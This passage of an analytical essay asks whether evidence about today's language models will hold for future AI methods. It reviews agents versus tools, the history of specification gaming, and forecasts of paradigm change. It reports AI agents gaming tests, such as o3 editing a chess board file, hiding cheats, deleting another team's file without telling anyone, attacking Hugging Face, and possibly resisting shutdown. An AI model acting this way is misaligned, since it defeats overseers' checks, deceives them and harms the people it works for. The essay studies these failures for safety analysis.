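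However, these products are much less independent than the fully autonomous agents in Gwern's argument. A customer typically gives a coding agent one job, can see what it is doing, and can require it to ask before taking certain steps. Sales of these products show that people will pay for software that acts, but not how much supervision they will give up.

### Whether agency makes a system more capable

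Gwern's second argument is that a system that can choose its own data and computation will learn more from the same resources than one that can't. This would apply even if customers only wanted answers.

Suppose a material cracks above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a laboratory wants to find that temperature to within about one degree. If it tests samples at random temperatures, it needs roughly 1,000 tests. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, each result halves the range and ten tests are enough, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Gwern finds similar choices at every level of machine learning, including which part of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on and how to design the network. The early version of AlphaGo reached a professional level by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

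Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool. This is true of capability if the agent can learn when to hold back, but the proof doesn't show whether an owner can trust the agent to do so.

Many of the choices on Gwern's list don't require a system with aims in the outside world. In the laboratory example, "test the middle of the range" is one line of code that anybody can inspect. For more complicated choices, Bengio and colleagues want a predictor to estimate what each possible experiment might reveal, and separate, audited software to choose one. They would also allow a learned component to select tools, provided that its training rewards only better predictions.

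Their rules do exclude learning from the results of the predictor's own actions, and on this point Gwern's argument is harder to answer. Random movements of a robot arm almost never pick anything up, so a system can learn very little about gripping from a recording of them. A robot that acts on its best guess, observes the result and tries again can improve quickly.

Developers' recent choices mostly support Gwern's argument. During 2025 they spent heavily on RLVR, presumably because learning from a model's own attempts improved results more than further imitation did. Letting a finished model look things up also helps. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 20.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and 24.9% when it could browse the web and run code. The gain is modest, and some of it may come from finding answers online. *Can an AI Scientist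 really discover knowledge?* (ARIA, 2026) reports that researchers are connecting AI to automated laboratories so that it can design experiments, run them and use the results to plan the next round.

But prediction from fixed data can still improve. OpenAI's figures show pretraining improving much faster in 2026 than in the years before, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build a powerful predictor. Nobody has yet trained a predictor and an agent with similar resources and compared them on difficult scientific questions, so we can only guess how much worse the predictor would perform.

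### Buyers who prefer limits

A company may prefer a weaker system whose behavior it can predict. A bank that lets an agent move money, for example, has to answer to customers and regulators for the agent's mistakes. Drexler expected bounded systems to win in the market partly for reasons like this. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but thinks "the pressure will always be there" to adopt them.

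Microsoft, which sells software to many cautious organisations, seems to see demand for limits on AI models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the company published a draft code for its own models in September 2026 that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down and fail a task rather than work around the rules. If the agents in the Hugging Face incident had followed such a code, those given impossible exercises would have reported that they couldn't complete them.

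The draft is weak evidence about what buyers will pay for. Microsoft had not yet used it in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. The draft also limits agents instead of replacing them with tools, since a model only needs to be stopped if it is acting on its own. It therefore supports the hope that companies will sell agents that put following their instructions ahead of succeeding, which is a more modest hope than Karnofsky's.

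Whether companies choose a tool over an agent depends partly on who pays for accidents. Suppose an agent would earn a company $50,000 a year more than a tool, but has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $10 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so a company that pays for the whole accident should buy the tool. If 90% of the damage falls on other people, the company's own expected loss is only $10,000 a year, and it should buy the agent. A law that made the company pay for all the damage would reverse that decision without any change in the technology.

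### Why these arguments outlast an architecture

All three proposals could still be used if something else replaced the transformer. Karnofsky's distinction applies to Google Maps, which is not a language model. Drexler's budgets and time limits are restrictions on how people use any kind of software. LawZero's rule against rewarding consequences could apply to any system that learns from data.

A change of method could still make it harder for developers to avoid building agents. If Sutton is right that the most capable systems will learn continually from their own actions, a developer who forbids such learning will fall further behind competitors than one who forbids it today. Developers may also produce agents when they intend to build tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective, and the ExploitGym agents' pursuit of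 a passing score is consistent with that.

The larger difficulty is that everyone able to build a dangerous agent has to choose not to. If 20 developers each had an independent 90% chance of refraining, the chance that all of them would refrain would be 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. In the carry-over argument, the probability that later systems will lack goals then depends on prices, liability and law. *AGI isn't just a technology* calls it implausible that people will collectively stop short of fully agentic AI. That forecast is reasonable if developers are left to compete, but governments could change the terms of competition, for example by requiring an independent guardrail on any agent that can spend money or run code outside its owner's systems.

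## What earlier changes of method in machine learning did to such claims

Each of these reassurances predicts that some property of current AI will last. AI has changed its main method about five times since the 1950s, so we can check how well such properties lasted before. Three of them are useful to follow:

- *Readability*: whether people can learn why a system gave an output by reading something.
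- *Goal pursuit*: whether a system is goal-directed.
- *Literal-minded reward maximisation*: whether a system pursues a measured score even where the score differs from what its designers wanted.

### From written rules to deep learning

Until the 1980s, most AI programs followed rules that people wrote. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to identify bacterial infections, had several hundred such rules. A doctor who doubted its advice could ask which rules had led to it. Some hand-written programs also pursued goals. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second and picked moves that led to good positions.

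Early programs could also satisfy the literal terms of a measure without doing what it was meant to reward. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko invented new rules of thumb and gave credit to older rules that had helped. One rule earned a high rating by adding its own name to the credits for other rules' discoveries.

In the 1990s and 2000s, statistical learning replaced many hand-written rules with numbers that an algorithm fitted to data. A spam filter built this way sorted messages without pursuing any goal. Engineers chose what to count, such as how often the word "free" appeared, and the algorithm calculated how much weight to give each count.

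A medical study from the 1990s shows how much readability could still matter. Researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One program produced readable rules, including a rule that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die. This was true in the records because hospitals gave those patients intensive care, but a hospital that sent them home because of the rule would have endangered them. A neural network predicted deaths more accurately. Rich Caruana, one of the researchers, later recounted that they decided against using it on patients because they couldn't see what else it had learned.

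Deep learning made that problem widespread. In 2012 a network with 60 million weights won the ImageNet contest in image recognition with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It worked from raw pixels, without engineers choosing what to look for, and nobody could tell from its weights why it chose a label. Networks like this also learned shortcuts, such as recognising a cow by the grass around it. But they only labelled pictures, so they had no goal to pursue.

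### From game players to language models and back

In 2013 DeepMind combined deep networks with reinforcement learning (RL) in a single design that learned several Atari games from the screen image and the score. By 2019, deep RL systems had beaten professionals at Go and at the strategy game StarCraft II. These systems pursued goals more skilfully than any earlier learned system, at least inside a game, and they gave no readable reasons for their moves.

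From about 2018 to 2022, language models reversed much of this. They learned mainly by imitating human text, with little reward for results, and people could talk to them in English. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, developers added large amounts of reinforcement learning that rewarded results. The models wrote long chains of thought, worked persistently on hard tasks and began to cheat on them.

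| Main method | What was new | Readability | Goal pursuit | Literal-minded reward maximisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules (1950s to 1980s) | People write the program's knowledge | High | Strong in games and planning, absent elsewhere | Rare, since few programs learned from a score |
| Statistical learning (1990s and 2000s) | An algorithm fits numbers to chosen features | Mixed | Mostly absent | Shortcuts in data |
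| Deep learning (from 2012) | The network learns its own features | Very low | Mostly absent | Shortcuts in data |
| Deep RL (2013 to 2019) | Deep networks learn from the results of actions | Very low | Strong within one game or task | Common |
| Large language models (2018 to 2022) | One network learns from a vast body of text | Readable output, unreadable weights | Weak | Rare in ordinary use |
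| RL-trained reasoning and agents (from 2024) | RL on results, on top of a language model | Readable reasoning, lately less informative | Strong over long tasks | Common again, with large differences between models |

People lost the ability to read a system's workings in 2012 and have not regained it. Language models made the output readable again, but that text can leave out what caused the answer.

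The other two properties have varied more with the training signal than with the type of network. The image classifiers of 2012 and the Atari players of 2013 used similar networks, and the chatbots of 2022 and the agents of 2025 used transformers. In both pairs, the systems that learned from the results of their own actions pursued goals and exploited loopholes much more. This is a small sample, and Deep Blue pursued a goal without such training. Still, it gives some reason to expect a new method to behave like an older one with a similar training signal, even one that had gone out of fashion.

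### What DeepMind had collected by 2020

The history of literal-mindedness is the fullest test of this. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind defined specification gaming as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They compared it to a pupil copying another's homework to get the marks. They had gathered about 60 examples.

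In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. If both blocks are 3 cm tall, stacking them raises that face from the table to 3 cm, but so does turning the red block upside down, which is much easier. The robot turned it over. To rule this out, the researchers would also have had to specify that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face and that the two blocks must line up.

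Other examples failed in different places:

- A boat in the racing game Coast Runners earned extra points for hitting green blocks along the course. The points were meant to guide it to the finish, but it went round in circles hitting the same blocks.
- A simulated hand learned to grasp an object from the judgements of people watching a video. It hovered between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it was grasping.
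- A simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, using a flaw in the simulated physics.

The hand is important because its designers had already replaced a written formula with human feedback, which moved the loophole from the formula to the people giving it feedback.

Krakovna and colleagues expected the problem to become harder as AI improved. A weak learning algorithm may do roughly what its designers wanted because it misses an intricate loophole that a stronger algorithm would find and use. The same ability can produce excellent results when the specification is right, as in AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol. They also warned that outside a simulation, a system might tamper with the computer that stores its reward.

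### Why the worry seemed out of date after ChatGPT

Byrnes recalls in *Foom & Doom 2* that after ChatGPT appeared, worrying about specification gaming became unfashionable in many circles, "almost a joke". Users could make a request in ordinary English, such as asking for help making paperclips, and the model would usually take it in the ordinary sense and give sensible advice about wire.

That was a fair description of the chatbots of 2023, but it conflated two explanations for their good behaviour. The models understood what people meant, and developers also applied RL gently, which has nothing to do with understanding. RL from human feedback used a learned model of people's preferences as the reward. That reward had loopholes of its own, so developers got good behaviour by not maximising it, using a penalty to keep the chatbot close to its pretrained behaviour. Byrnes notes that when developers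 optimised such a reward harder, the result was gibberish along the lines of "bean bean bean", which scored well but was useless.

RLVR, in which a program checks the answers, removed much of that restraint, because developers want the model to raise its score as far as it can. Byrnes predicted in 2025 that "literal genie" failures would return in a future kind of AI whose reward function people write as code. RLVR already used such rewards, and the failures returned in the existing kind of AI.

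### How the cheating came back

Palisade Research told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) gives the figures from the latest version of the study. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview tried to hack in 36% of 123 runs. Palisade also reported that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had not had the same training in reasoning, hacked only after being told that normal play would not work. This comparison suggests that the newer training led models to hack without that prompting, though the models also differed in other ways.

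By the summer of 2026, such behaviour was routine. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked unrelated systems or probed the evaluation software. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception.

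Part of this depends on what counts as cheating. If nobody has forbidden a web search, an agent that looks up the answer may just be resourceful. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested this by giving 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% legitimately. A detailed warning that threatened automatic failure cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, so much of the cheating was due to unclear rules. But eight models still cheated under the strictest prompt, four cheated more under some of the warnings, and the cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure.

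Cheating also spreads between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work, though that instruction nearly invited cheating. Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted had a much larger effect, and 94% of agents who saw one then cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not seen one.

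### Large differences between models of the same kind

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models. It gives each model's cheating rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tasks are ordinary. In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without telling anyone.

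| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with public weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, although all of these are language models. A buyer who knows only that a system is a language model with RL on top can therefore predict very little about how often it will cheat. The differences must come from finer details, such as how carefully each developer closed the loopholes in its training tasks and what it trained the model to do about those that remained. Newer models from the same developer often did better, as Claude Opus 5.5 did compared with Opus 5. The estimates are rough, and Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for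 Opus 5.5.

Several of the strongest models are at the top of the table, among those that cheat least, which counts against a simple reading of the 2020 forecast that greater ability always means more cheating. AISI also found no relation between a model's ability and its tendency to cheat, and its researchers blamed training and alignment techniques, according to the news site CyberScoop. Krakovna and colleagues were right that the problem would persist and that cheats would become more elaborate. They also wrote that designers would need to improve their specifications as fast as agents improved, and a few developers seem to have done something like that, at least for the situations in these tests.

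Even a 0.8% rate would produce 8,000 cases of cheating in a million tasks. The rates may also differ outside the tests, since a model can behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Vaid's results suggest that an agent's behaviour when working alone is a poor guide to its behaviour in a group.

### The worried side extrapolated too

People who feared AI also reasoned from a particular picture of it. In a March 2008 talk, for example, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro said that a chess robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, unless people designed it very carefully (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*, transcript). He said it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", and that it did not matter whether the builders used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

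Omohundro based this on a coherence argument. Competition removes flaws such as circular preferences from companies and animals only when a rival is already exploiting them. An AI that could rewrite itself would look for every possible flaw, so it would end up close to an ideal maximiser of some utility function. Almost any such function is easier to maximise by staying switched on, keeping the same goals and gathering resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument for staying on to the remark that a machine can't play chess when it is switched off.

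The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, and a 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. In the paper, he argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals will share certain intermediate ones, such as preserving themselves. One of his examples of a final goal was counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He thought an AI with a goal like this would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

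Both writers reasoned from an ideal agent rather than from any existing machine. The deep RL systems of the next few years looked like early steps towards that agent, but language models did not. The first widely used general-purpose AI had something like human manners and no evident final goal, so developers got a human-like system before one whose final goal was to count sand.

Bostrom had listed a route by which this could happen. He wrote that people might predict an AI's motives from its design, from the intermediate goals it would share with other agents, or from *inheritance*, if its makers copied it from a human template. He had in mind a detailed scan of a brain. Learning from human text turned out to be a looser form of copying. He also warned that inherited values could be corrupted when people later enhanced the system, and critics of RLVR now have a similar fear.

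### How far each side's forecasts held

Early evidence went against Omohundro's example of a chess system that resists being switched off. DeepMind's AlphaZero became far better than any human at chess in 2017 and never tried to prevent its own shutdown. It is fair to reply that he was speaking of sufficiently powerful systems and that AlphaZero had no information about anything beyond the board, but this reply also means that no weak system could have counted as evidence against him.

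A smaller prediction in the same talk has held up better. He warned that if a chess robot's goal were to raise the number in its register of wins, it could increase the number without playing. He thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal as the outcome they wanted in the world. Seventeen years later, o3 edited the board file, although it had been told to win the game.

The evidence on shared intermediate goals is mixed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gathered tools and access to pass a test, as both writers would expect. But some of them gave up their own chance of passing to help the others, which is strange behaviour for a self-protective maximiser. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI* treats the behaviour of OpenAI's o1 as a sign that the predicted drives are appearing. Perhaps they are, but a model trained on many stories about machines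 fighting for survival could resist shutdown for that reason alone.

Bostrom did not expect AI to misunderstand people, although critics sometimes add that he did and that chatbots proved him wrong. In his book, an AI told to make people smile might alter their facial muscles. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the chapter, gives his reply to the objection that the AI would know what its makers meant. He agrees that it would, but says its goal would be the smile. The cheating models of 2026 fit that description fairly well, since some of them disguised cheats that they evidently knew people would reject.

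A better criticism is that language models understood ordinary requests long before they were powerful, so developers can use that understanding during training. If developers had to specify a goal before a system could understand English, they would have to write it in code and get it right. The low cheating rates at the top of Gray Swan's table suggest that using a model's understanding in training helps.

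People who offered the reassurance that chatbots interpret requests in their ordinary sense were right about the chatbots of the time. They predicted that this would continue, but that prediction failed in about two years, without any change in the basic network. The TechTalks article predicting little further progress in 2023 was less accurate still. Omohundro and Bostrom were more accurate about what happens when developers train hard for a result, but they gave little warning that a long period of mild, imitative AI would come first, or that its habits would partly survive what followed.

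### How soon the method may change again

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander disputes the view that danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI) is distant because AGI may require a new paradigm rather than language models. He arranges AI methods in a family tree. All current chatbots share a recent ancestor, and they share a much more distant one with everything else descended from early neural networks. So the useful question is how far back the branch to AGI splits off. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects AGI to come from deep learning but not from language models, while Gary Marcus thinks it will combine deep learning with something else.

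To estimate how long a new branch might take, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. His figures fit this version:

chance that something *T* years old lasts at least *t* more years = *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*).

The formula follows from one assumption, that we are looking at a random moment in the thing's life:

1. Let *f* be the fraction of its life that has passed. If the moment is random, *f* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.
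2. Its whole life is then *T* ÷ *f* years.
3. It has at least *t* years left if *T* ÷ *f* is at least *T* + *t*, which means that *f* is at most *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*). The chance of that is *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*).

Transformers date from 2017, so in 2026 they are nine years old. The rule gives them a 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, chance of lasting three more years, which leaves a 25% chance of an equally important successor in that time. The chance of one within nine years is 50%. Alexander's arithmetic is right, both here and for deep learning, which he dates to 2010, but the rule gives very different answers for other points on the same tree.

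| Starting point | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of a successor within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | about 20 years | 59 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years 4 months | 16 years |
| Transformers (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years |
| Written reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |

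When the next change of paradigm should be expected under this rule depends on what counts as a paradigm. If the reasoning models of 2024 count as one, another change of that size is more likely than not by 2028. A change away from neural networks in general may not come for most of a lifetime.

### Objections to the calculation

The assumption that we are asking at a random moment is weak. Applied in 2019, when transformers were two years old, the same rule gave them only a 22% chance of lasting until 2026, and they did. One such case proves nothing, since events with a 22% chance do sometimes happen, but it shows how much the estimate depends on when it is made. The tree may also be misleading. The gaps between its last five entries are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. They may be shrinking because progress is speeding up, or because people list recent changes that will look minor in twenty years.

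Alexander considers the objection that the easy discoveries have already been made. He replies that fields usually gain researchers as they grow, which keeps the time between advances about constant, and that AI has gained them unusually fast. He also argues that a new design could come into use faster than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but most of that time went into building larger models, and laboratories now have the computing power to train a new design at full scale straight away. Some designs seem likely to take longer than this suggests, because today's chips and software suit transformers, and a method that learned continually from experience might need years of experience as well as computing power.

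A successor as important as the transformer might also lack what AGI requires. If only half of such inventions would supply the missing ingredient, the 25% chance of a successor within three years becomes a 12.5% chance that the first successor arrives in that time and supplies it. Alexander concludes that sceptics who think AGI needs a new paradigm should expect the missing ingredient in three to five years with 25% probability. This requires the stronger assumption that the next big change will supply that ingredient.

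Alexander's last argument is hard to reconcile with the calculation. He thinks laboratories will not risk a new method while larger language models keep improving. When improvement stops, he expects them to spend a few months trying alternatives they already have, and then resume progress at the old rate. If he is right, the date of the change depends on when language models stop improving, and hardly at all on the age of the transformer. Laboratories also do not always wait for improvement to stop. OpenAI reportedly adopted recurrent depth while its models were still improving quickly.

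The past changes also suggest that the next method may be added to the present one instead of replacing it. Developers added RLVR to pretrained transformers, and that was enough to bring back literal-mindedness, which was last common in 2019. RLVR is a small branch on Alexander's tree, but it affected literal-mindedness more than the transformer did.

### If AI does the research

Lindy's Law measures time in years, but what produces new methods is research. If AI makes research on new methods *s* times as fast, each future year counts as *s* years, and

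chance of a successor within *t* years = *st* ÷ (*T* + *st*).

Alexander expects AI to speed up the field, so he treats the figures from Lindy's Law as an upper limit on the wait for a successor to transformers. If the field moved twice as fast, the chance of a successor within three years would rise from 25% to 40%. At five times the speed, it would rise to about 63%.

Two things could weaken this effect. Testing a new design means training networks, so a laboratory with many ideas and a fixed number of chips may not work much faster than before. AI researchers could also focus on improving language models, which would delay the need to replace them.

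It also matters what developers ask AI researchers to look for. A search for methods that raise a benchmark score has the same weakness as the reward for the Lego robot. It will favour any design that raises the score, even one whose reasoning people can't read or whose cheating they can't stop, unless developers also score those things.

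## Whether evidence from language models applies to later kinds of AI

When a new method arrives, people will have to judge how much of what they learned from language models still applies. Writers disagree sharply about this, even those who agree that language models are fairly safe and will never become artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### The claim that one limit keeps language models both safe and weak

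Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, argued that optimists and pessimists were using the word "AI" for two different kinds of system. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people want. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. The classic worry is about systems that are like humans in one respect. They model the world, plan privately and act to bring about the outcomes they want. Humans and some groups of humans are the only known examples.
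2. Among humans, intelligence increases the power to reach goals and to deceive, and people whose values differ only slightly have often been vicious enemies. A much more intelligent system with slightly different values would therefore be very dangerous.
3. Studies of language models suggest that they do not plan privately in this way.
4. Language models are therefore a different kind of system and will not become AGI.
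5. What they lack is also what would make them dangerous, so the limit on their danger is a limit on their ability.
6. Companies want AGI, so they will eventually remove the limit, and the classic worry will then apply in full.

Optimists usually accept the third step and conclude that AGI will be safe too, whereas Ruthenis accepts it and concludes that language models will not become AGI. The optimists must also assume that language models will develop into AGI, and Ruthenis that AGI is impossible without private planning. Ruthenis puts the burden of proof on the optimists, arguing that it would be extraordinary if researchers had already found a complete recipe for intelligence.

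In the fifth and boldest step, Ruthenis expected that language models 1,000 times larger, with the same training, would not gain agency or end the world. Ruthenis also expected that they would never found a new science or revolutionise technology on their own.

One worry is that an engineer with a sound argument that current models are safe could make a small design change that removes a limitation the argument relied on. If the new model works better, the engineer could train a larger one without anyone rechecking the argument, because the system still looks like a language model with a minor improvement. Recurrent depth is a mild example of such a change, because it makes models more capable by loosening the limit that forces them to write out long reasoning.

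### How the claim fares against the models of 2026

Ruthenis wrote that language models "are not going to do anything really interesting". On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) in the newsletter Understanding AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

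However, the prediction covered only models trained as they were in 2023, and developers have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR). A defender of the prediction can say that developers thereby removed the limit on ability, as Ruthenis predicted they would try to. The question is then whether danger increased along with ability.

Danger has increased with ability to some extent. Training that rewards results has made models better at long, difficult tasks, and it is also the most likely source of the aim that led agents to attack Hugging Face. But greater ability has not always brought greater danger. In Gray Swan's tests, several of the strongest models were among those that cheated least. A system can also search for a proof, weighing options and looking many steps ahead, without having any goal outside mathematics. So models have gained at least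 one impressive ability with much less danger than we would expect if a single limit held back both.

Founding a new field of science is harder than proving a famous conjecture, and Ruthenis may still be right about new fields. METR's staff, for instance, found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. The claim is also hard to test because Ruthenis doesn't say how much a developer can change before a system stops being a language model. If RLVR is enough of a change, the claim still stands, but it no longer applies to any leading model on sale.

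### How much goal pursuit an ability requires

A reviewer whose response is printed with the post accepts its main point, that facts about one AI system need not hold for another, but rejects the idea that a predictor can't become an agent. Much of the data that networks learn to predict records decisions by people who wanted something, so a network that predicts those decisions well may contain most of what it needs to pursue goals itself.

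The reviewer also thinks that existing AI has probably captured some of the brain's key algorithms, because fairly simple methods now do well at so many tasks. But the reviewer takes little comfort from how well current models behave. In the reviewer's account, catastrophe becomes a serious possibility when three conditions hold together:

- The AI has a complex goal that is hard to specify.
- It must act in situations that developers cannot simulate well and in which some mistakes would be catastrophic.
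- The task requires so much ability that the AI could plausibly make such a mistake.

No AI system met all three conditions when the reviewer was writing, so the good behaviour of existing systems was weak evidence of how a system that met them would behave. The agents in the Hugging Face incident came closer. They acted outside any simulation and had the skill to break into a real company, although the stakes were far from catastrophic. Their conduct is therefore better evidence about later systems than polite behaviour from a chatbot.

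Another reader objected to the phrase "nearly no data", saying the important question is how much dangerous goal pursuit a system needs before it can do something valuable, such as produce new science. Only observation can answer that. An AI might have needed to be as driven as a chimpanzee before it could summarise a novel. It might even have wanted to summarise novels, and manipulated its users into giving it more. Language models turned out to be useful without drives like these.

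The commenter estimated the strength of this evidence as between 1.5 to 1 and 2 to 1. A ratio of 2 to 1 means that what we see in language models is twice as likely if AI can greatly speed up science without dangerous goal pursuit as if it can't. Someone who initially gave that possibility a 30% chance should raise it to about 39% at 1.5 to 1, or 46% at 2 to 1. The commenter expected each new observation to count for more as systems became more like AGI.

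Ruthenis answered with a story about a tribe that adopts a stray puppy from a more advanced city. The puppy grows up loyal, and the tribe concludes that the city's rulers mean well. The story is a fair warning about generalizing from language models to later kinds of AI, because the puppy's loyalty is evidence about the rulers only if they share whatever makes it loyal. But models that prove famous conjectures are less like the puppy than the chatbots of 2023 were, so the analogy is now somewhat weaker.

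### Byrnes's forecast of a brain-like successor

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes predicts that language models will be succeeded by "brain-like AGI", which would use the same kind of learning algorithm as the human brain. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes thinks it begins in a nearly random state and learns from there. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees diverged, yet it enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple algorithm can do all this and that language models do not have it. He predicts, for example, that they will never found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

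He expects this AI in perhaps 5 to 25 years and thinks developers could train it from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card. Getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence might take 30 person-years of research or less, whereas he cites an estimate of millions of person-years in the scenario AI 2027. If so, people would have almost no time to study the new systems before they became dangerous and would have to rely on whatever older evidence still applied.

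*Foom & Doom 2* places brain-like AGI in the family of "actor-critic model-based" reinforcement learning (RL), closer to DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero than to a chatbot. In outline, such a system works like this:

1. An actor proposes a plan.
2. A world model predicts what would happen if the system followed it.
3. A critic estimates how good that outcome would be, and the system carries out plans that the critic rates highly.
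4. Afterwards, a reward signal that programmers have written in code corrects the critic.

This system would lack the imitation that gives chatbots most of their decent behaviour. It would also get all its competence from RL, so developers would have to optimise harder than they do when they train chatbots on human feedback. Any flaw in the reward would therefore matter more.

Byrnes thinks good motives are possible. He suspects that human compassion and respect for norms come from the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code in the brain, and that programmers could write something similar if they knew what it was. In the later post *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he still calls this an unsolved problem.

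The brain proves that a different and very capable learning algorithm exists, but not that researchers will find it before language models reach AGI, or that it would run on one graphics card. Byrnes bases the graphics card claim on his own views of what the brain computes. In 2025 he answered the objection that companies would already have found such an algorithm by saying that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a $1 million prize. Its proof the following year fits his point that solutions can stay hidden for a long time, but fits less well with his view of language models, since he expected them to help find the new paradigm only as ordinary research tools.

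If Byrnes is right, the evidence that still applies to the successor is mostly worrying. The successor would also use RL, the source of findings about how systems exploit badly designed rewards. But it would not imitate people, and the findings about kindness come largely from models that do.

### The case that AI is easy to control

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued the opposite in a 2023 essay, "AI is easy to control", where they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, not counting deliberate misuse. Byrnes (2023) quotes the essay at length and replies to it in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*.

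In their essay, Pope and Belrose compare training an AI with raising a child. Parents can't adjust a child's brain directly, so they rely on rewards, punishments and good examples, yet these crude methods usually produce fairly decent adults. Developers, by contrast, can read and change every number in a network, and gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, calculates how to alter each weight to get the behaviour they want. Pope and Belrose call this "white-box" control and conclude that AI should be easier to shape than people are.

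Byrnes thinks the comparison gives parents too much credit, because children are born with social drives that make them want to fit in. He also argues that most of the essay would no longer apply if developers trained powerful AI in a very different way from language models. Belrose flatly denies this, and says that the arguments need only some form of white-box optimisation. The essay's main arguments differ in how much they depend on current models:

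| Argument | What it needs | Would it hold for brain-like AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Training can change each weight in the direction that improves behaviour | Gradient descent | Largely, though Byrnes expects a cruder process to shape its desires |
| Training removes secret plots, because their circuits could do something more useful | Gradient descent, and a plot that uses up capacity during training | Doubtful |
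| Developers control everything the AI sees | An AI that changes little through its own thinking | Only weakly |
| Developers can reset the AI and repeat an experiment exactly | Fixed weights or saved copies | For saved copies, but not for one that has gone on learning |
| AI learns human values before it becomes dangerous, because they are easy to learn | Plenty of data about people, and training that turns knowledge of values into motives | It could learn the values without adopting them |
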